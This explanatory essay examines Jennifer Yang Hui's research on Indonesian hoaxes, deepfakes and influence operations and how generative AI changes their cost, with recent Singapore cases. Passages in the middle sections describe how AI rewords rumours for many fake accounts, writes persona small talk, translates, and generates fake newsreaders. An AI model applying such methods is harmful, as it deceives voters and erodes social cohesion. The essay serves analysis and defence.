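# Jennifer Yang Hui on misinformation, deepfakes and influence operations, and what generative AI changes

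## Who Jennifer Yang Hui is and what the published work covers

Jennifer Yang Hui is a researcher on social media and politics in Indonesia who wrote as an Associate Research Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS) in Singapore. Yang Hui's work is mainly about who creates online falsehoods, why people share them, and how they affect multiracial and multireligious societies. The known publications date from 2008 to April 2021, before tools that generate text and images on request came into wide public use, so readers have to infer what the work implies for those tools.

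Writers in this field use several terms loosely, so definitions come first. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does while hiding who is behind it or how it works. It often uses disinformation, but it can also use true material published under a false name. Generative AI means models that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

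"Fake news", the phrase Yang Hui used most in 2018, is much older than this technology. Koh and Chen (2026), reporting on an industry roundtable for the research programme AI Singapore, point to a *New York Times* headline that used it over a century ago. They think generative AI has brought an old problem back to public attention. Writing about Indonesia, Yang Hui also uses "hoax", the local word for online falsehoods in general, to describe politically motivated smear campaigns.

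CENS is a research unit of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University. CENS's *About us* gives its founding date as 1 April 2006 and lists three programmes, on cyber and homeland defence, social resilience, and radicalisation. Yang Hui's writing touches on all three. Lowy Institute's *Jennifer Yang Hui* lists three research interests: the role of social media in contemporary Indonesia, the evolution of social media architecture (such as how many times WhatsApp lets a user forward a message), and epistemology, or how people come to know things. The interest in epistemology relates to a recurring question in Yang Hui's work about why many people trust a relative's message over a ministry's.

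Some of this writing appeared as RSIS Commentaries, which are short pieces on current policy questions. RSIS publishes them with a disclaimer, reprinted in CENS's *Defending Singapore Against Foreign Interference* (2019), that the views are the authors' own and not the school's official position. Yang Hui's Commentaries are therefore evidence of Yang Hui's views, not those of RSIS or the Singapore government.

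### The publication record

Yang Hui's earliest known work is on extremism. *The Internet in Indonesia* (2008) traces the development of the internet in the country and the effect of radical websites there. A journal version appeared in *Studies in Conflict and Terrorism* in 2010.

By 2014 Yang Hui was writing about elections. In an RSIS Commentary that June, Yang Hui (2014) warned that social media data was a problematic guide to how Indonesians would vote for president. In July Yang Hui told Channel NewsAsia that software used to gauge the mood of posts could mistake sarcasm for praise (RSIS, *The Social Media Battle*, 2014). A second Commentary, *Indonesia's Future Elections* (2014), noted that the consultancy PoliticaWave had predicted 53.8 per cent for Joko Widodo (Jokowi) and his running mate, close to the official 53.2 per cent. Yang Hui now expected such forecasting to grow.

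These pieces treat online talk as a noisy but usable sign of what voters think. Four years later, Yang Hui wrote about people who fake that talk for money. PoliticaWave appears again in the 2018 work, as the source of a finding that rumours about a revival of the Indonesian Communist Party were the top topic on social media in late 2017.

Yang Hui's work specifically on falsehoods begins that year. The main items follow in chronological order, and Yang Hui is the sole author unless the entry names others. Most of the dates and co-authors' names come from *Disinformation and Online Harms*, CENS's list of its publications on the subject.

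- February 2018: *Fake News as Shared Challenge* (2018), a written submission to Singapore's Parliament on Indonesia's experience with hoaxes.
- March 2018: *Countering Fake News*, a policy report surveying initiatives around the world, with Gulizar Haciyakupoglu, Dymples Leong and Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman.
- November 2018: "Crowdsourcing Terror in Indonesia", a blog post on social media and violent extremism, which VOX-Pol's *Indonesia* page lists. VOX-Pol is a research network on online extremism.
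- Before the 2019 Indonesian elections: an article for the Lowy Institute's magazine, *The Interpreter*, on WhatsApp's limit on forwarding messages.
- April 2019: an op-ed in *The Diplomat* on fake news in the Indian and Indonesian elections, with Pravin Prakash, and a CENS workshop report, *The Age of Rages*, with five colleagues.
- March and April 2020: two op-eds on images and video, "Tagging Manipulated Media in a Polarised World" in *International Policy Digest* and "The danger meme" in *The Interpreter*.
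- April 2020: a chapter on hoaxes in Indonesia's 2019 elections, in the yearbook *Southeast Asian Affairs*. In the abstract, which RSIS reprints, Yang Hui holds that neither regulating platforms nor teaching digital literacy is enough alone.
- April 2020: *COVID-19: What Changes – and What Doesn't*, an RSIS Commentary with fourteen colleagues, which includes a passage on pandemic hoaxes.
- May 2020: *Backwash of Uncertainty* (2020), an RSIS Commentary with Cameron Sumpter on how misinformation and blame during the pandemic deepened social divisions.
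- June 2020: *Pandemic and Beyond* (2020), an RSIS Commentary with Teo Yi-Ling on phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract passwords and other personal data.
- October 2020: an article with Jordan Newton on the Muslim Cyber Army, an Indonesian online network, for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology.
- December 2020: "Preparing to counter the challenges of deepfakes in Indonesia", an op-ed in *The Jakarta Post*.
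- April 2021: a report on an RSIS webinar series about "DRUMS", the centre's acronym for distortions, rumours, untruths, misinformation and smears, with three colleagues.

Much of this work is short and written for policymakers or newspaper readers. Even the parliamentary submission, which has seventy footnotes, synthesizes press reports, surveys and other scholars' studies and contains no original data. Its value is in how it organizes the Indonesian material. Its account of any single case is as reliable as the news report it cites.

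### What the record contains on generative AI

Yang Hui's published work includes one piece on deepfakes, the *Jakarta Post* op-ed, and no known piece on generative AI as a whole. The three Commentaries of 2020 all concern the pandemic, and only the one on phishing mentions AI. In it, Yang Hui and Teo suggest using AI tools defensively, to track phishing sources and tell real websites from fake ones. They expected phishing to become more sophisticated with "technological advances", but did not discuss machines writing the emails. The last dated item, the webinar report, came out more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

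Yang Hui's colleagues wrote the centre's later pieces on AI. CENS lists a 2022 book chapter on deepfakes by Dymples Leong, a March 2023 op-ed by Benjamin Ang, Terence Ho and Shashi Jayakumar on civil servants using ChatGPT, another op-ed that month by Asha Hemrajani on China's deepfake rules, and a July 2024 Commentary by Ang and Muhammad Faizal on deepfakes and national security. Ang's work is easy to confuse with Yang Hui's because they both worked on falsehoods at the centre and gave evidence to the same parliamentary committee. Ang, head of CENS, testified in person, according to Ambrosetti's profile *Benjamin Ang*.

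The list omits the parliamentary submission, the WhatsApp article and the fifteen-author Commentary, and it stops in July 2024, so a missing title proves little by itself. Still, no later work by Yang Hui has surfaced elsewhere. Yang Hui seems to have left RSIS, whose directory of associate research fellows has no entry under that name, and Yang Hui's current post is unknown. Yang Hui may have published views on generative AI somewhere obscure, but the known record gives no basis for attributing any to Yang Hui.

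### Fake news as a spectrum

Yang Hui's submission of February 2018 sets out the general scheme behind the shorter pieces. In January 2018, Singapore's Parliament had appointed a Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods to examine how falsehoods spread online and how the country should respond. The committee invited written evidence, and Yang Hui's paper became Written Representation 82. It starts with a definition, because Yang Hui thought a government needed to know what it was responding to before choosing a response. It also presents Indonesia as a case from which Singapore could learn, and it closes with recommendations.

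The definition comes from a report that six RSIS researchers had published that January. It describes fake news as a spectrum, from foreign state campaigns to fictions that do little harm. The spectrum includes disinformation, misinformation with or without a political agenda, and content fabricated for entertainment or money. Yang Hui adds that these categories can change and often overlap. According to the submission, disinformation campaigns call for national security measures, while existing law can deal with domestic political falsehoods and falsehoods for profit. For what citizens share without a political agenda, it recommends media and digital literacy education, which teaches people to judge what they read and watch.

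Yang Hui's example of a foreign campaign is from the 1960s, when Czechs and Soviets stirred up anti-American sentiment in Indonesia. Law and media literacy would not have been enough to counter it, because no Indonesian court could have tried planners in Prague or Moscow, and ordinary newspaper readers had little chance of checking material that a foreign government had prepared. The state has to discover such a campaign, expose it and deal with the government responsible. Yang Hui writes only that such campaigns deserve "full attention in terms of national security" and does not say what measures to take.

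Yang Hui considered domestic campaigns the greatest danger to Indonesia's stability. The example given is the Saracen Cyber Team, a syndicate that combined profit and politics by spreading hate speech through many social media accounts for paying clients. The police could reach these suspects, and Indonesia already had laws to charge them under. Its government relied on Articles 156 and 156(a) of the Criminal Code and on the Electronic Information and Transactions Act, which it had amended in 2016. However, the two Criminal Code articles punish hostility towards groups and offences against religion, not falsehood as such, so they are better suited to prosecuting a syndicate that sells hate speech than someone who spreads a sober-sounding lie about a candidate's finances.

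Yang Hui cites the media scholar Ross Tapsell, who observed that ordinary citizens share much of Indonesia's fake content themselves, and suggests that they do so because they believe it or enjoy it. One pandemic post, which Sumpter and Yang Hui describe as popular, claimed that Jokowi's government had set aside 19 airports as entry points for infected Chinese migrants who were being used as weapons. If a frightened man forwarded it to his family, with no client or campaign behind him, prosecuting him would punish him for something he sincerely believed. Showing him how to check such a claim might stop him from forwarding the next one.

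But whoever wrote the airport post may have had different motives from the man who forwarded it. The scheme sorts people by motive, and several kinds of people can pass on the same post in an afternoon. The writer may deserve a criminal charge while the forwarder needs educating. Often nobody knows who the writer was. Yang Hui concedes that it is difficult to verify whether an item belongs to a deliberate disinformation campaign, which an official must know to choose the right response. To get around this, the submission calls for a variety of approaches from the whole of society at the same time. That is sensible, but it means officials can use the scheme to divide work among security agencies, police and schools, not to decide what to do about a particular post as it spreads.

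The categories also have smaller problems. Yang Hui tends to use "disinformation" only for foreign campaigns and calls domestic ones "misinformation campaigns", but a syndicate that lies for pay intends to deceive, so it produces disinformation in the ordinary sense. The choice of word matters because, in this scheme, the label determines whether the security services or the courts respond. The definition also includes content that people fabricate purely for entertainment, but the scheme offers no specific response to it.

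None of the categories depends on how someone made the falsehood. This is the scheme's main advantage for anyone applying it to generative AI, which Yang Hui was not considering. A foreign intelligence service, a paid syndicate and a bored teenager can all use the same image generator and still fall under different headings that call for different responses. The generator can change how much each of them can produce, and at what cost.

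## How falsehoods are produced and spread, and what generative AI makes cheaper

Yang Hui's 2018 submission describes an "ecosystem" of hoaxes in Indonesia, and most of the people in it have a place in a chain of production. A client pays for a smear, and a syndicate writes it and posts it from many accounts. Buzzers and minor celebrities repeat it, and it reaches closed chat groups, where ordinary users pass it on. Some hoaxes have no client and start partway along the chain. Generative AI has made several of these steps much cheaper, while others cost about as much as before.

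### From the client to the family chat group

Clients are the hardest people in the chain to identify. Yang Hui cites a report by the PPATK, Indonesia's financial intelligence agency, that undisclosed "high profile individuals" had transferred money to the Saracen Cyber Team. Police also arrested organisers of the December 2016 rally against Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, the Chinese Christian governor of Jakarta known as Ahok, on suspicion of paying Saracen for fake news. These are suspicions reported in the press, not court findings. In an interview for VICE's *‘This Is Pure Business. It Has Nothing to Do With Personal Politics’*, Ibang spoke of "political investors" who spend heavily on social media armies. In 2014 each campaign team ran its online troops under a clear chain of command, but the troops later split into small factions. By the 2019 election, according to Inside Indonesia's *Election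 campaigns and cyber troops*, both presidential camps were using influencers and cyber troops with no formal link to the campaign. That makes it easy for a candidate to deny having ordered anything.

The police said Saracen was one syndicate among many. Saracen used so many accounts because a rumour looks like public opinion when fifty apparently unrelated people repeat it. Researchers and platforms call it coordinated inauthentic behaviour when accounts act together while posing as independent people. Running such accounts used to take a lot of work. In a Guardian report archived by News Sniffer, a man named as Alex describes running fake accounts with a team in Jakarta. Most of his avatars were pretty young Indonesian women, and between political posts he used them to complain of broken hearts and share pictures of breakfast.

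Buzzers sell access to an audience they already have. Yang Hui's submission describes them as Twitter users with more than 2,000 followers who take money to send short, personal messages at rush hour, when people stuck in traffic are looking at their phones. Micro-celebrities use their online following to draw attention to political causes. Candidates hired both groups in the 2017 Jakarta election. Two thousand followers is not many, so buzzers are probably useful more because they seem like acquaintances than because they are famous.

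From there a story can move into WhatsApp groups, where only members see the messages. Yang Hui argues that many Indonesians regard politicians, the press and open social media as partisan and prefer to hear things from people they know. The RSIS site's abstract of the 2020 chapter on hoaxes calls this "horizontal trust" and lists it with anonymity and weak critical skills as a reason hoaxes caught on in 2019. The submission offers limited evidence for this preference. It cites a survey in which "only" 67.2 per cent of Indonesians trusted the mass media, but that is two thirds of them, and the figure alone does not show that they trust their relatives more. The submission also ranks Facebook as the platform most used to spread hoaxes, ahead of Twitter and Instagram, but police can watch public posts far more easily than private chats. Yang Hui calls the role of closed groups important but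 under-explored.

### Saracen and the Muslim Cyber Army

Unlike Saracen, which worked for money, the Muslim Cyber Army (MCA) seems to have been motivated mostly by conviction. Indonesian police uncovered the group in February 2018. The Globe Post cites the authorities as saying that it spread false news and hate speech to weaken the government. Police arrested 14 members, who kept in touch through a WhatsApp group called The Family MCA, and kept looking for a mastermind.

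It is unclear how organised the Muslim Cyber Army (MCA) was. Yang Hui's submission to Parliament calls it both a "syndicate" and an "unorganised network of individuals", while Yang Hui and Newton (2020), in *Toxic #Cybercampaigns*, call it "loosely-organised". By their account, the MCA grew out of the campaign to unseat Ahok in late 2016, after his remarks about the Qur'an. Social media influencers set up branches in their home towns, and one prominent activist trained others as Islamist "cyber troops". With Ahok gone, the movement turned on President Jokowi. It continued after Jokowi won re-election in 2019, and even after his defeated rival, Prabowo Subianto, made peace with him. Members hacked accounts, got others deleted and hunted down alleged blasphemers.

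Generative AI helps the two groups differently. A syndicate that pays writers can replace some of them and either keep the savings or lower its prices. A volunteer network has few wages to save, but members who cannot draw or edit can now make polished posters and videos. The polish may not matter much. Yang Hui and Newton describe how opponents of the Islamists circulated a "poorly-photoshopped" image tying a cleric's attacker to a banned Islamist group. The police found that the link was fabricated, but people had shared the picture despite its poor quality.

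### Images and deepfakes

In "The danger meme" (Lowy Institute, 2020), Yang Hui argues that governments preparing for elections should pay more attention to images. Images stir emotion in a way that text does not, people are bad at spotting manipulated photos, and software that gauges the mood of posts does not interpret images well. Producers of disinformation had already adapted, with clients increasingly hiring Indonesian buzzers to work on Instagram instead of Facebook and Twitter, and hiring more "click farmers" to make posts look popular.

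Yang Hui concluded that sophisticated tools such as deepfakes were "peripheral in the larger goal of disinformation". Misleading media can also be made by simple means such as cutting or mislabelling, and are then called cheapfakes. Ahok's conviction for blasphemy followed the spread of one on Facebook, a clipped video of him. In March 2020 somebody made another by trimming a video of Joe Biden so that he seemed to endorse Donald Trump's re-election.

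That conclusion rests partly on how hard deepfakes were to make. In 2020 a convincing one took more skill and effort than a simple cut, so people chose the cut. That difference is much smaller now. But Yang Hui also observed that a simple cut was often enough, and making deepfakes easier to produce doesn't change that.

The article's proposals are mostly about images too. It recommends that governments prepare a crisis communication plan before an election, and that the plan include their own memes and videos. Yang Hui thought the law might one day have to require device makers and social media companies to adopt digital provenance, which records where a file came from, because neither had much commercial reason to do so. The article also proposes more research in media forensics, hackathons to attract students to the field, and teaching people to read images critically.

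*Preparing to counter the challenges of deepfakes in Indonesia* (Yang Hui, *The Jakarta Post*, 17 December 2020) begins with Rizieq Shihab, leader of the Islam Defenders Front, who had just returned to Indonesia. An Instagram account posted a clip in which Rizieq mocked Jokowi as "Jokodok". The account called the clip a deepfake, and some hardliners believed that Rizieq was a victim of such fakes. The claim that AI had made the clip was false. It was an edited recording of a religious parade in 2015, and it had not spread far. Supporters can excuse an embarrassing recording by calling it a deepfake even when it isn't one.

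### What generative AI makes cheaper

In April 2026, Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, explained on television how AI-generated misinformation is made. According to the summary in NUS School of Computing's *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (2026), a language model writes the script, and other tools synthesise the voice, create the video and edit it, all quickly and cheaply. In a radio interview reported in the school's *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he?*, Tung said that the capability is not new, but access to it has changed. The tools now run on an ordinary desktop computer, where a company cannot refuse requests as it can on its own servers.

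Generative AI mainly makes the syndicate's part of the chain cheaper. A language model can reword one rumour fifty ways, so that fifty accounts can post it without visibly copying one another. It can also write the small talk that Alex had to invent for his avatars, and an image generator can make their pictures of breakfast. The same generated face can be used on several accounts. VOA and the analytics firm Doublethink Lab found an AI-generated woman called Alina, supposedly a Russian living in Singapore, on more than one TikTok account. The accounts appealed to the patriotism of overseas Chinese and made money from it.

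Translation also costs less, because a client can order the same story in Malay, Tamil and Mandarin without hiring anyone who speaks those languages. Local knowledge is harder to automate. Malay Mail (2026) reported on more than 30 YouTube channels whose videos attacked Singapore's government in computer-generated Mandarin. Some videos alleged that former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong was about to remove his successor, Lawrence Wong. The subtitles were in traditional Chinese characters, although Singapore uses simplified ones, so the makers either overlooked the difference or meant the videos for viewers elsewhere.

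Most of the measured evidence is about output, which indicates cost only indirectly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted 3,006 AI content farms (websites that publish AI-written articles in bulk) by March 2026, up from 2,089 five months earlier, according to The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026). That 44 per cent increase would be hard to explain if each site still needed a staff of writers. But some of it may come from NewsGuard getting better at finding the sites, and content farms may be run only for advertising money.

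AI can also do a political consultant's work, but that doesn't guarantee a paying client. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that someone had used its Claude model to build a voter-targeting system for all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The same operator tried and failed to win a contract from the country's communications regulator, according to CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026).

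### The TikTok network that CNA found

In July 2026 the Singapore broadcaster CNA published *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*, an investigation that shows both the savings from generative AI and their limits. It reports on a network of at least 30 accounts that posted over 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. About 500 of the videos made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, and these drew more than 3 million views in total.

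Nearly all the videos showed a well-groomed woman presenting the news. Many opened with a real event and then added something false. One falsely described Singapore's foreign minister pleading with China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass Singapore's port. Thairath Online explains in *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) that the accounts shared scripts, voices and faces and posted at similar times, so that one producer could look like many sources. Half the accounts used the same audio tracks. Distorted lip movements and stiff heads revealed the use of AI. Thairath Online's figure of 98 per cent covers images that were "AI-generated or altered", though some headlines gave it as the share of AI presenters, which is a narrower category.

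Shared scripts suggest a single producer but don't prove it, because accounts also copy each other. TikTok closed two accounts in the sample for deceptive behaviour after CNA passed on its findings.

Three million views over 500 videos is an average of about 6,000 each, or about 5,500 if the total covers all 550, which is small for a platform of TikTok's size. The average may not be typical, because two or three hits could account for most of the views while hundreds of clips drew almost nobody. The total also doesn't measure how many people watched, since one person may have watched twenty of the clips. Viewers of Mandarin videos may live far from either country, and view counts don't measure whether they believed what they saw.

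The network's output was also modest. It posted 550 videos in nine months, which is about two a day across all accounts, or 18 per account over the whole period. A few people with a camera could have made that many, but without AI it would have been hard to show so many presenters while hiring none of them and exposing none of them to arrest.

### Why an audience is still expensive

In January 2024 a senior figure in Golkar, an Indonesian political party, shared a deepfake of the late president Suharto on X. Baharudin (2024), in *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation*, reports that it drew 4.2 million views in five days, more than CNA's whole network of TikTok accounts had drawn in nine months. The comparison is rough, because the platforms count views differently and a speech by a man who died in 2008 is more of a stunt than a deception. Still, the Golkar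 politician had a party, a name and an election behind him, while the TikTok accounts had to start from nothing.

A famous face does not seem to be enough to draw a large audience to a fake video. CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) describes clips that use the likeness of the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They had drawn just over a million views in total, an average of roughly 3,900 each.

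People who run fake accounts therefore work to build an audience, sometimes slowly. A Taiwanese bureau said in 2025 that a company called Wubianjie posted about "soft topics" to widen its reach before trying to sway opinion, according to The Star's *Anti-Indian posts on Singapore* (2026). The Star's *‘Are you single, old man?’* (2025) found that many AI personas have negligible followings while others using the same methods do well. A Facebook page called Health and Happiness, which mixed AI-made and stolen content, had more than 470,000 followers. A user reposted its false story about a baby dying after 20 vaccines in a Singapore complaints group with 260,000 members.

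It is quicker to use someone else's audience than to build one. In 2025, a fake video of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, announcing new rules for cars gained millions of views. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) reports that high-profile accounts kept spreading the claims even after fact-checkers had debunked the video and it had been taken down. Those accounts played the same role as Yang Hui's buzzers, whether or not anyone paid them. Spreading a falsehood in a family WhatsApp group is harder still, because AI can write the message but a member has to decide to forward it. If content keeps getting cheaper, a larger share of a campaign's cost should go to people who already have followers or trust.

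### Whether cheapfakes and paid people already did the job

A sceptic could still ask what AI has added, since Indonesia had plenty of falsehoods before these tools existed. Yang Hui's submission cites a ministry figure of 800,000 websites that had spread fake news, though the ministry may have counted loosely. Old methods also remain in use. Monash University's *Deepfakes, Trolls, and Cybertroopers* notes that buzzers were "in full swing" before the 2024 election, alongside a deepfake of a candidate speaking Chinese. In 2026 Singapore's government acted against 14 posts claiming that Indians were overrunning the country. According to Singapore Law Watch, the posts used real footage of crowds in Little India and at a religious festival. Ministers saw no sign of a coordinated campaign.

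The objection is right about the damage a single item can do, since none of the AI videos described here had an effect comparable to the clip of Ahok. But a cheapfake needs existing material. Somebody had to wait for Ahok to make a speech that could be edited misleadingly, whereas the makers of the TikTok videos could invent a diplomatic humiliation and have a newsreader announce it the same day. AI also makes this work possible for people who could never have paid a team like Alex's.

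Differences between languages lend the reply some support. Benjamin Ang of CENS told CNA that fact-checking in Mandarin lags behind English, so a falsehood in Mandarin can circulate uncorrected for longer. Cheap translation lets people who don't speak Mandarin exploit that gap. The TikTok and YouTube videos do not show that this happened, since their makers may well have spoken Mandarin. Clearer evidence would be a small group running convincing accounts in several languages that none of its members speak.

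## How false content can divide a multiracial society

Yang Hui's main worry is that falsehoods reduce trust. In the 2018 submission, Yang Hui writes that rumours and conspiracy theories "clearly reduced trust" between Indonesians of different politics, cultures and religions, and between citizens and their government. They might also harm relations between countries. Singapore's ministers describe the same danger as a threat to social cohesion, meaning trust and cooperation between a society's racial and religious groups, and between those groups and the state.

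The argument starts with a suspicion that some people already hold about another group. A falsehood then seems to confirm it. People who believe the falsehood trust the group less. They also trust the government less if it seems to side with the group. If the group shares a language or religion with a foreign country, the suspicion can spread to that country, whose government may then react.

### Identity smears in Indonesian elections

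Most of Yang Hui's evidence comes from three elections. In 2012 Jokowi, the mayor of Solo, ran for governor of Jakarta with Ahok as his running mate. So-called black campaigns portrayed the two as communists, foreigners and proselytisers. These campaigns intensified in 2014, when Jokowi ran for president against Prabowo. In both years hoaxes claimed that Jokowi, a Javanese Muslim, and members of his family were Chinese and Christian. Yang Hui thought such labels could put off some voters in a country that had kept both minorities out of the presidency.

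During the 2017 election for governor, in which Ahok ran against Anies Baswedan, a poster showed a man in white religious dress with a sword and warned of an Islamic revolution if Anies lost. Ahok lost the election.

But most of the candidates these smears targeted won. Jokowi and Ahok won the Jakarta election in 2012, and Jokowi became president in 2014. Yang Hui also mentions a Chinese woman whose opponents called her a communist when she ran for mayor in West Kalimantan in February 2017. That candidate, Tjhai Chui Mie, won. Ahok later lost after mass protests and while on trial for blasphemy, so it is hard to say how much the hoaxes contributed to his defeat.

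Yang Hui could reply that the argument is about trust, and that a candidate can win an election that leaves the two camps hating each other. That is true, but the submission contains no measure of trust between Indonesia's religious or ethnic groups before and after any of these elections, so "clearly" is too strong a word for what it shows.

Yang Hui gives only one example of harm between countries, from December 2016. Indonesian authorities had arrested four Chinese nationals for planting chilli seeds contaminated with bacteria. Media reports then falsely accused China of using a biological weapon, and the Chinese embassy expressed concern about anti-Chinese sentiment online. Yang Hui quotes a press report that Islamists were confusing China's rise with the position of Chinese Indonesians. Still, the embassy's reaction was mild, and Yang Hui gives no case in which a hoax changed what either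 government did.

### Why Singapore is exposed

Yang Hui saw two similarities between Indonesia and Singapore that made divisive hoaxes a problem for Singapore too. Singapore is one of the world's most religiously diverse countries and has several ethnic groups, so hoaxes could exploit the same kinds of division. People in both countries also rely on private chat groups. A 2016 survey Yang Hui cites found that 97 per cent of Singaporeans used WhatsApp. But the submission describes no Singaporean hoax, and Yang Hui concedes that the two countries are very different. Indonesia's smears came mostly from domestic politics, where syndicates such as Saracen had local clients, while Singapore's government has worried more about content from abroad.

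Yang Hui co-wrote *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* with five others (Abdul Rahman, Haciyakupoglu and colleagues, 2020), and nothing indicates who wrote which part. The paper defines foreign interference as deliberate, covert and deceptive action by a foreign body, with hostile intent, that disrupts another state's politics. One form is the "hostile information campaign", which need not contain falsehoods, since fake accounts can also amplify a real grievance.

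One of their cases comes from 2018, when Singapore and Malaysia were disputing sea and airspace and Singapore's government noticed a "curious" spike in critical comments from anonymous accounts. The spike is weak evidence of interference, since annoyed citizens of either country can also post anonymously. In another case, from 2015, China's ambassador to Malaysia openly told ethnic Chinese Malaysians in Kuala Lumpur that China would "not sit idly by" if anyone infringed its interests or its citizens' rights. China's government later apologised.

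Abdul Rahman and colleagues also warn governments against calling too many things foreign interference. Citizens may decide that the real aim is to restrict free speech, and that belief can itself divide a country.

Foreign content matters more in Singapore than it would elsewhere because of the country's population. Chinese Singaporeans are 75.5 per cent of the population and Indians 7.6 per cent, according to government figures for 2025 that Toh Han Shih cites in *Asia Sentinel*. The official languages are English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and all of them have far more speakers abroad than in Singapore. A video made for viewers in China can therefore reach Singaporeans without translation, even if its maker never had them in mind. K. Shanmugam, then home affairs and law minister, told Parliament in 2021 that the racial and religious mix was "easily exploitable by different countries",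 according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Cites Open Economy, Connectivity as Risks for Foreign Interference* (2026).

### The posts about Indian Singaporeans

In June 2026, Singapore's government ordered Google, Meta and X to block local users' access to 14 posts about Indians, mainly in Chinese. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026), the posts claimed that multiracialism was a façade to please the West and that the Chinese majority was the true source of the country's stability. They also claimed that Indian politicians would favour Indian immigrants, and that the government was distancing itself from China while neglecting the threat of a growing Indian population. One post compared that growth to a "concentration of curry".

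This is close to the pattern Yang Hui described in Indonesia. The posts set one race against another, accused the government of taking sides and brought in a foreign power. They also touched on a grievance Singaporeans already had. The Online Citizen's *Public response to MHA's OCHA action on anti-Indian content* (2026) found that the reaction centred on immigration and employment. Some people who raised those subjects may have had nothing against Indians, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the posts from an ordinary argument about jobs.

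The content's origin is less like that of Yang Hui's cases. The ministry thought it had probably started on a platform based in China. Edwin Tong, the law minister, said that "various foreign netizens" had likely produced it "organically", according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore blocks 14 social media posts targeting Indian community* (2026). But investigators saw deliberate efforts to spread more of it in Singapore. A month later, the government still had no evidence of a coordinated campaign by any government or organisation. Zachariah (2026), in *Disinformation campaigns out of China*, attributes such posts to independent content creators. If that is right, the creators may have wanted only traffic, with any damage to social cohesion a by-product.

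There is no sign that AI was important. The ministry did not mention it in its June statement, and the footage of crowds was real. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigation findings on social media posts targeting Singapore’s Indian community* (2026) records that Goh Pei Ming, a minister of state, told Parliament in July that AI-enabled and inauthentic content had increased in recent years. He was speaking about content on many topics, not the 14 posts.

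Most of the people who saw the posts may not have been in Singapore. An account with over five million followers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, posted a video claiming that Indians were taking over the country, and it drew more than 66,000 likes. The Star found that a YouTube channel of the same name, which reposted the account's videos, had 199 subscribers. When a reporter asked Tong whether blocking the posts might publicise them, he said the issue was "not just about traction" but about cohesion. A government can reasonably act before a post becomes popular, but a post that hardly anyone in Singapore sees can have little effect on relations between Singaporeans.

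### Corrections in English, videos in Mandarin

Benjamin Ang explains why such content might do more harm in Singapore than its audience suggests. His March 2026 commentary for RSIS, *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t*, examines Chinese-language videos about supposed turmoil in Singapore's leadership. With AI, a 20-minute video costs only one or two US dollars to make. Many of the channels use the same script word for word. The content is misleading but not clearly illegal.

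Ang argues that experts who look for falsehoods in Singapore work mainly in English, and that platforms' automatic filters are worse at slang and cultural context in other languages. An official correction in English may never reach someone who saw the video in Mandarin. If it does, the people behind the video can present the correction as an attempt by English-speaking elites to suppress the truth. Nearly half of residents mainly speak English at home, and language use varies with age, education, income and immigration status. Ang fears that people who get their news in different languages will come to believe different versions of the same events.

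That division would only partly follow racial lines, because it could also separate an elderly Chinese Singaporean who watches Mandarin videos from a grandchild who reads the news in English. Yang Hui's account of hoaxes is mostly about religion and ethnicity, and does not cover such a split within one ethnic group. Ang's mechanism is plausible, and cheap AI video makes it more plausible, because the makers can produce new stories faster than a small fact-checking team can answer them. The commentary gives no estimate of how many Mandarin speakers in Singapore watched the videos, or how many of those viewers believed them.

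### The meeting that never took place

The campaign about Indonesia in the autumn of 2026 bears on the last part of Yang Hui's argument, about relations between countries. It began with real losses, as by June the Jakarta stock market had fallen by about a third since the start of the year and the rupiah had hit record lows. Kolette Lim reported in the *South China Morning Post* that some social media users were alleging, without evidence, that Singapore stood to gain. Officials from the two countries were still on good terms, and talks in Jakarta that month produced six commercial agreements, according to Black Dot Research's fact-check *Is Singapore the mastermind behind the weakening of the Indonesian rupiah?* (2026).

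In October Muhammad Lutfi, a former Indonesian trade minister, accused Singapore's state investors GIC and Temasek of pressing MSCI, a company that compiles stock indices, to downgrade Indonesia's market so that foreigners could buy Indonesian assets cheaply. Dino Patti Djalal, a former deputy foreign minister, questioned the accusation. Within days, posts claimed that Dino and the pollster Saiful Mujani had visited the Singapore ambassador's residence on 18 October. Some included footage of the street outside the embassy. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore embassy rejects claims of meeting with Indonesian figures, says it’s ‘disinformation’*, reports that Dino was at a climate event in Perth that day. Both men and the embassy denied that there had been a meeting.

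*Coordinated disinformation campaigns target Singapore over Indonesia markets and made-up meeting* (CNA, 2026) reports that CNA's fact-checking team, CNA Verify, found close to 400 posts about the market and the meeting, with nearly 12 million views in total. That is about 30,000 views per post, compared with roughly 6,000 for the AI newsreaders that CNA had found on TikTok. The counts cover different platforms, but a former minister's accusation and a falling stock market probably attracted more interest than the AI newsreaders could.

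Some accounts posted similar wording and images in quick succession, and some profiles had the same creation date. CNA Verify saw this as a sign of coordination but could not identify who ran or paid for the accounts. According to EconoTimes, only about 2 per cent of one TikTok network's posts were about the meeting, and the rest dealt with Indonesian politics and government programmes. Experts thought the aim might be to weaken critics at home, in which case Singapore was being used in a domestic political fight, much as China was in the chilli case.

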